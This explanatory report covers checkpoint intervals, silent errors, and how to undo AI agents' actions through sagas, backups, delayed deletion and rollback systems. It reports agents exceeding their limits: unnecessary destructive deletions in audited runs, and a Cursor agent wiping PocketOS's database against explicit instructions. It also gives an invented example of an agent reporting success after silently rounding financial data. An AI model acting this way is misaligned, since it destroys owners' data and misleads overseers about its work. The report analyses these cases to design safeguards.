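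If redoing work takes only 64% of the original effort, the best interval is 1/√0.64, or 1.25, times as long. Akewar and Ranjan advise taking one checkpoint at the first safe opportunity and adding more only when a task has several demanding steps. Their runs had three or four long steps, with nearly three quarters of the work in the first, so this advice may not suit runs of a hundred steps.

### How often to check for silent errors

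A silent error does not stop the agent, so a save is useful only together with a check. Suppose that after every W steps the agent runs a check costing V steps and, if the work passes, saves it at a cost of C. If the work fails, the agent returns to the last save and redoes the whole stretch. An error therefore costs W steps, wherever in the stretch it occurred, instead of the W/2 that a crash costs. The overhead becomes

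(V + C)/W + hW,

and the best interval is

W = √((V + C)/h).

*On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) analyses this problem for supercomputers, where a silent error might be a flipped bit in memory. In that model too, if there is one check per save, all the work in the stretch with the error is lost. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives the same square-root rule for agents.

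If an agent makes a silent error on 1% of its steps, and a check and a save together take as much work as 4 steps, the best interval between checkpoints is √(4/0.01), or 20 steps. Checking and saving then add 20% to the work, and redoing steps after errors adds another 20%. If the errors were crashes instead, and a save alone took as much work as 4 steps, the best interval would be 28 steps and the total overhead 28%.

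The 40% figure is slightly too low, because a stretch can go wrong again when the agent redoes it. A 20-step stretch is free of errors with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so the agent needs 1.22 attempts on average. Each attempt costs 24 steps with its check and save, which makes 29.3 steps for every 20 steps of progress, an overhead of 47%. The same calculation for other intervals gives:

| Steps between checks | Overhead by the simple formula | Overhead with repeated failures |
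|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85% | 89% |
| 10 | 50% | 55% |
| 20 | 40% | 47% |
| 40 | 50% | 64% |
| 80 | 85% | 135% |

Zhao, Guo and colleagues derive an exact formula, which gives a best interval of 18 steps between checks, with an overhead of 46%. Missing this interval slightly makes little difference, but checking too rarely is worse than checking too often. An agent that checked a 500-step task only at the end, and started again after every failure, would need about 150 attempts on average. With a check every 20 steps, the overhead stays at 47% however long the task is.

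Zhao, Guo and colleagues tested their formula on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 calculations, each using the previous result. The model got about 5% of steps wrong. With each check counted as 1, 4 or 16 model calls, the formula predicted best intervals of 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, and the measurements agreed in all three cases. However, the checks were perfect because a program could compute the right answer, and most agent tasks have no such program.

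If saving adds almost no overhead, as in DeltaBox, an agent could save after every step and still check only every 20. After a failed check, it could find the last good save with a search like the one Aupy and colleagues suggest, testing the middle save, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on. In the example, where a check takes as long as 4 steps, the search would need four or five checks, or 16 to 20 steps, and would recover only about 10 steps of sound work on average, so redoing the whole stretch would be quicker.

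### When a checkpoint preserves the error

A checkpoint saved without checking the work first can contain the error. Restoring a checkpoint from step 10 of the website run would have brought back both the pages in the wrong folder and the agent's belief that it was inside the repository. Checking just before each save guarantees a good checkpoint only if the check catches every error.

Suppose each check catches 30% of the errors present, independently of earlier checks. The chance that an error gets past six checks is

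0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12.

Each time a check misses the error, the harness saves another bad state. If it keeps only the last six saves, the last good one will already be deleted in about 12% of cases when a check catches the error. The harness would need to keep 13 saves to bring this below 1%.

Weak checks also make the agent redo more work after each error. An error now lasts for 3.3 checks on average (1/0.3), so the agent has to redo 3.3 stretches instead of one. In the worked example, the best interval falls from 20 steps to 11, and the overhead rises from 40% to at least 73%. This assumes that somebody can tell which save is the last good one. Running the same weak check on the old saves would not reliably identify it, but a targeted test usually can once the error is known. In the website run, for example, a person could search each saved conversation for the first statement that the agent was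 in the repository.

When a system keeps only a fixed number of saves, saving more often can increase the risk that all of them contain an error by the time it is detected. Aupy and colleagues calculate this risk for a supercomputer that keeps its last three saves during ten days of work. A silent error occurs about every nine hours and is detected after about 18 minutes on average. If a save takes ten minutes, the best interval between saves is about 100 minutes, and the risk is about 1 in 2,600. If a save takes one minute, the best interval drops to under 35 minutes, and the risk rises to about 1 in 2 because the three saves cover a much shorter period.

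An agent harness whose saves add very little overhead could have the same problem. One remedy is to keep some older saves, such as every tenth one, along with the latest. Aupy and colleagues propose studying such schemes.

Saves have to last for weeks to help with errors that surface after delivery. Claude Code keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session's last save, according to Anthropic. Hermes keeps 20 checkpoints per project. These limits are probably enough for errors found during the work, but some of the silent failures in Wu's personal assistant lasted longer than a month. Anthropic and Cursor both tell users to rely on git for permanent history.

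### Early errors and shared blind spots

The formulas treat every step as equally risky. If errors are more common at the start, the first intervals should be shorter, as Bautista-Gomez and colleagues explain for computers that fail most often early in a run. But the best interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the error rate, so the rate has to fall by three quarters before the interval doubles. At the rates estimated above for terminal runs (5.6% per step at first, then 3.3%), the best interval would start at 8 steps and rise to 11 if a check and save takes the equivalent of 4 steps.

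Early errors matter more for which saves to keep. An error at step 2 spoils every checkpoint after it, so a harness that deletes its oldest saves first will delete the only good one. Keeping the starting state for the whole run avoids this. A check before the agent's first edit also seems worthwhile, however many steps the agent has taken, because Shen and colleagues found that failed coding runs have often gone wrong by then.

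The best interval also differs between runs. *Cadence* (2026) tested a monitor that read a coding agent's recent steps at fixed intervals and gave it advice. On 155 tasks it had failed without a monitor, the agent solved 24% with an interval of 3 and 14% with an interval of 15. On the 145 tasks it had solved alone, longer intervals worked better, so frequent advice apparently did some harm. A harness can't identify the kind of run in advance, but it could check more often after the first signs of trouble.

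A blind spot that all the checks share is a more serious problem than a badly chosen interval. Suppose the check has a 60% chance of catching half of all errors and no chance of catching the other half. The first check still catches 30% of errors overall, as before. But after six checks, the share that remains is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4⁶ ≈ 0.50,

or about 50% instead of 12%. Further checks of the same kind would leave it there, and no choice of interval would help. Until someone finds the hidden errors in another way, every save made after them is bad.

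### When restoring would have helped

Even a good checkpoint helps only if the agent does better on its next attempt. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough to recover in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In another 56, they thought the restored agent would have repeated the error because the fault was in the plan, the brief or a rule for when to stop. In the other 4, the wrong state had spread to places that agents shared, which restoring one agent's state does not fix.

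The 35 runs are consistent with the finding that checkpoints would have reached the error in only one run, because that count included only controls that could also have detected the error. Checkpoints don't detect errors, so in nearly all of the 35 runs something else would have had to find the error and trace it to the right step. Even then, restoring would have lost most of the agent's work, since the errors typically began less than a fifth of the way through the run.

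The 56 may be too pessimistic, because a language model doesn't make the same choice every time. If an agent makes a certain planning mistake in 80% of its attempts, one restore has a 20% chance of avoiding it, and five restores have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of avoiding it at least once. The harness would still need a check that recognises the good attempt. More attempts won't help if the brief is wrong, as when the CaptainAgent manager passed on a garbled task, because they all start from the same text. Nobody restored the agents in the 95 runs to see what they would do.

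A restored agent has a better chance if someone tells it what went wrong. Claude Code and Cline let the user restore the files and keep the conversation, so the agent keeps what it has learned. But in the website run, the conversation also contained the false belief, and the problem would have recurred unless the user corrected that belief. Restoring only the conversation would have removed the belief but left a folder of pages that the agent had no record of writing. Restoring both to step 1 and adding an instruction to confirm the current folder would probably have fixed that run.

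A restored agent may also repeat outside actions that it has already carried out, such as a payment.

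## Which actions can be undone, and for how long

Restoring a checkpoint recovers the agent's own files and conversation, but it doesn't reverse a payment or unsend an email. Whether people can repair an error they find late depends on what kind of action the agent took and how long that action can be undone.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

An action is reversible if a later action can restore exactly the state that existed before it. *Revisable by Design* writes this as

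exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id,

which means that carrying out action a and then its inverse leaves the world as it was. Renaming a file and then giving it back its old name is an example.

An action is compensable if nobody can erase it but a new action can offset it, as a refund offsets a payment. Both transactions stay on the bank statement, and the customer goes without the money until the refund arrives. An action is irreversible if no later action can restore the earlier state or adequately make up for its loss. Emailing a confidential customer list to a stranger is irreversible, and so is overwriting the only copy of a file.

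The same command can be reversible in one situation and irreversible in another. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Somebody must have saved the full earlier state, whoever undoes the action must already have permission to restore that state, and no outside party can have seen the changed state or acted on it. Suppose an agent lowers a price from €50 to €5 by mistake. The shop's owner can change it back in a minute, but if a customer has already ordered at €5, restoring the price doesn't settle what happens to the order.

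Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can call through MCP, a standard way of connecting models to outside software. They judged that 203 can change something, and that 115 of those (57%) can do so irreversibly. The labels are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a class for actions that are harder to undo. Whether an action can be undone can depend on details that aren't clear from the tool's name. In their tests, reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three brought back text from a rich-text editor.

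Irreversibility and lock-in can each occur without the other. After the website agent was locked in, a person could still have moved its pages. An agent can also permanently destroy something the task doesn't need and still finish the task, in which case the run has no lock-in.

### Compensation in long database transactions

An ordinary database transaction takes effect completely or not at all. If it fails halfway, the database discards everything it has done so far. To guarantee this, the database may have to make other transactions wait, which becomes a problem when one transaction lasts for hours. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting such a transaction into shorter ones that each take effect immediately. They called the whole sequence a saga. Each step T has a compensating transaction C, and if the saga fails after step j, the system runs the compensations in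 reverse order:

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

For example, an agent opens an account for a new customer (T₁), charges it €200 for a course (T₂), and then finds that the course is full. The system refunds the €200 (C₂) and then closes the account (C₁). The refund has to come first because the system couldn't refund a closed account.

Unlike a single transaction, a saga lets other people see its intermediate results. If the agent reserved the last hotel room before the saga failed, cancelling the reservation frees the room but doesn't bring back any guest who found the hotel full and went elsewhere.

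A saga also compensates only for failures that the system detects. If the agent enrols the customer in the wrong course and every step succeeds, the saga ends normally. Someone who finds the mistake three weeks later can still run the compensations by hand, but by then the course may have started and the organiser may refuse a refund.

### A migration that rounds amounts, found on day 45

An invented example shows how the chance to undo an action can expire. An online service charges its customers tiny amounts and stores each charge to four decimal places, such as €0.0437. On day 0, an agent assigned to move the charges into a new database column gives that column two decimal places, copies the amounts and deletes the old column. The database rounds €0.0437 to €0.04 without an error message, the website keeps working, and the agent reports success. On day 45, an accountant finds that last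 quarter's charges no longer add up to the total the company reported at the time.

Nobody can calculate the old amounts from the new ones, because €0.04 could have been anything from €0.0350 to just under €0.0450. The company keeps each nightly backup for 30 days, so on day 45 its oldest backup dates from day 15 and contains the rounded amounts. The last backup with the original amounts, from the night before the migration, expired around day 30.

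If a developer has kept an older copy, restoring it would bring back the exact amounts. But the company would lose the 90,000 valid records added since then, at about 2,000 charges a day, along with every new customer and change of address. A better method is to load the old copy as a second database and transfer only the old amounts into the live one. Some hosting companies make this easy. Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026) describes restoring a database to an earlier moment as a separate service, which leaves the original untouched.

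Even this would repair only the charges made before day 0. Later charges went straight into the two-decimal column, so no backup contained their exact amounts. Someone would have to recalculate those amounts from usage logs, if the company still had the logs.

The agent could have avoided all this by adding the new column and keeping the old one, with the website writing every new charge to both. On day 45, a developer could then have widened the new column and copied the exact amounts back without losing any records. Subtracting one column from the other would also have revealed the rounding on day 0.

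The general rule is that a way back must last longer than people take to find the error. If an error takes D days to come to light and the company keeps a way back for R days, it can use that way back only if

R > D.

Nobody knows D in advance, so a fixed R covers only some errors. Suppose the chance of finding an error is the same every day and the average delay is 15 days. If backups were kept for 30 days, e⁻², or about 14%, of errors would surface after the backups were gone. Keeping them for 60 days would reduce that to about 2%. Real delays may have a longer tail, and some failures in Wu's personal assistant went unnoticed for more than a month. Deleting old data after a particular check is safer than deleting it on a set date. Here, the company could delete the old column once an accountant had completed one set of quarterly accounts with the new one.

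### Undoing an error without losing later work

Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when a system undoes an agent's edit to a file that somebody has since changed. They tried three methods on small text files. Restoring the whole saved file erased the later work in all eight cases. Restoring it only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit preserved the later work but left the agent's error in place.

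The third method, a three-way merge, compares the saved original with the agent's version and the current version to work out who changed what. In all four cases where the agent's edit and the later edit were in different paragraphs, it removed the agent's edit and kept the later one. When both edits had changed the same line, it left the decision to a person.

Databases and git had similar problems. In a database test, the agent created a table and somebody else added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but erased the other person's row. In a git test, a contributor made a commit (a recorded set of changes) after the agent's. The documented way to undo the agent's commit was to move the branch back one commit, which removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. The contributor's file survived on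 disk.

These cases were deliberately simple, so they don't show how often undoing goes wrong in practice. They do show why delay matters even when every saved copy survives. An undo command that is correct immediately after an error may act on the wrong target a week later, and the longer the delay, the more later work it can destroy.

### Unsafe actions in runs that passed

Rahman and colleagues audited agent runs, including ones that had solved their task, and found 65 unsafe actions. The most common were overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13). Their main AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated all 65 as unnecessary for the task and 75% as irreversible. In 97% of cases, the agent had not acknowledged any risk.

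The agent that deleted the only copy of an experiment to free disk space destroyed weeks of computation, yet the benchmark scored its run as solved. The agent ran on a test machine, so probably nobody needed the results. On a real machine, the owner might not have noticed the loss until they next looked for the experiment.

Such cases were rare. Depending on the judge, between 3 and 14 solved runs contained an irreversible, destructive action, or 0.3% to 1.2% of the 1,151 solved runs that Rahman and colleagues counted. The finding that every unsafe action was unnecessary may also be partly due to the judging, since the judge was unlikely to flag a deletion that the task required.

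Telling agents to ask permission before risky actions would probably have prevented few of these cases, because the agents gave no sign of seeing a risk in 97% of them. Searching commands for dangerous words would have missed 77% of the actions. Protection that doesn't depend on recognising the danger, such as a storage system that keeps deleted files for a while, would probably have helped more.

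### Two deletions that people noticed immediately

In April 2026, an agent deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that the agent was the coding tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task, it deleted the database in nine seconds to "fix" a problem with login credentials, although its instructions prohibited destructive actions without explicit permission.

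The outage lasted 30 hours. Jer Crane, the founder, said that the last three months of reservations were gone. He presumably said this before the company recovered its data, two days after the deletion. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it called the deletion "the most destructive, irreversible action possible", but the recovery shows that it was reversible. Smith (2026) says in a blog post, *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, that the agent also deleted the backups. That could explain why the recovery took two days, but Mallett doesn't mention the backups being deleted.

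The other incident probably didn't involve AI. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that the production company Mastiff had let an AI agent into its server, and that the agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) reports that this happened five weeks before the planned premiere on 22 November and that there was no backup to restore. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and concluded that human error was to blame and no AI was involved. TV4's programme director said that a backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the season again, but TV4 had to postpone it until 2027.

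People noticed the damage almost immediately in both cases, so neither is an example of an error that surfaces late. There was no quick way to undo the damage, and discovering it faster would hardly have helped once the data had gone. The television case also shows that backups can fail, and a company that has never tried restoring its own may not find out until the day it needs them.

### Staging copies and delayed deletion

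Letting an agent work on a copy can keep its actions reversible. Railway offers isolated Linux machines for this purpose (*Changelog #0308*, 2026). A developer can save a prepared machine, make several copies, let agents try different approaches and destroy the copies afterwards. But the machines can also connect to a company's existing databases, and if an agent changes a live database, destroying its machine doesn't reverse the change.

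A staging copy protects the real data only until somebody approves the work. If the agent in the migration example had run everything on a copy first, the website would have worked there too. The company would then have made the same change to the live database, unless somebody had compared the amounts.

Delayed deletion is useful even after a deletion has been approved. When an agent deletes a file or database, the storage system hides it and erases it only after a set period, perhaps 30 days. With such a delay, PocketOS could have recovered its database within minutes. This works only if the agent lacks permission to erase things immediately, since it may otherwise do so as part of the same mistake.

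In the run with the full disk, delayed deletion would have saved the experiment but freed no space, because it only hides a folder on the same disk. The agent would still have been stuck and might have deleted more folders. To continue, it would have had to find temporary files it could permanently erase, or ask for more space.

### Undo systems built for agents

Few systems for long-running agents can undo the agents' actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory and state in agents, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in 27 of 435 works, or about 6%. Mechanisms that undo effects outside the agent, such as payments and deletions, were even rarer.

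Some recent systems apply the saga method to agents. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) pairs actions with compensations in advance and records what the agent does in a log. If the task becomes unrecoverable, the system works backwards through the log and compensates for each action, without relying on the model to work out how. *POLAR* (2026) describes two others. SagaLLM has a language model write the compensating actions while it plans the work. This is more flexible, but the model can get the compensation wrong too. STRATUS uses a separate undo agent, which keeps a list of executed actions and reverses a group of them depending on a score for how severe the system's problems are.

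Other systems focus on what the agent should remember after going back. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together but adds information from the failed attempt. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* gives the agent a tool to request a return to an earlier state. The agent must give a reason, such as no longer believing an earlier assumption, and it keeps a lesson about the failure after the return. Keeping this information could help because restored agents tend to repeat their mistakes.

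All of these systems depend on someone or something detecting an error. The rounding migration would not have triggered a compensation, because every command succeeded. After a late discovery, the log may be the most useful part, because a person could use it on day 45 to work out which actions to compensate for and in what order. The company would have to keep the log at least until then, and some of the compensations might no longer be possible.

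### What it costs to keep a way back

Asking a person before every action that is hard to undo takes time. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 1,209 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, none involving an attack, and found that the system would have stopped to ask 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Only 119 of the 770 successful runs would have finished without a request. A simpler rule, asking before every action that writes anything, would have led to 1,895 requests, so their more detailed rules saved people no time. Saving copies of private files before the agent changed them removed only one request, because few actions qualified.

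A rule that required approval only for severe actions would have produced 1,087 requests, still nearly one per run. People who receive many harmless requests may start approving them without reading. Automatically saving the old state takes less of their attention, at least for files and databases.

Some ways of undoing an error require much more storage than others. In the migration example, keeping the old column of 10 million amounts, at 8 bytes each, takes 80 megabytes. If a full backup of the company's database is 500 gigabytes, keeping nightly backups for 30 days takes 15 terabytes, and keeping them for 90 days takes 45 terabytes. Keeping nightly backups for the first 30 days and weekly ones for the next 60 would reduce the total to about 39 backups, or 19.5 terabytes. The last good backup might then be up to a week older than the error, but that matters less if the company uses it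 only to recover particular values.

Keeping old data can also conflict with privacy. When a customer asks a company to erase their personal data, the company may have to make sure nobody can recover it. Every old column, hidden file and backup is another place where the data survives, and a full restore can bring back records the company had properly erased. The company then has to erase those records again, which requires a list of past erasures that doesn't itself reveal too much about the customers.

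A company can encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and destroy the key when the customer leaves, which makes the copies in old backups unreadable without anyone having to search for them. But if an agent destroys the wrong customer's key, that customer's data can't be recovered from the backups. A short delay before the system destroys a key would give people time to notice the mistake, though the customer's data would remain readable until then.
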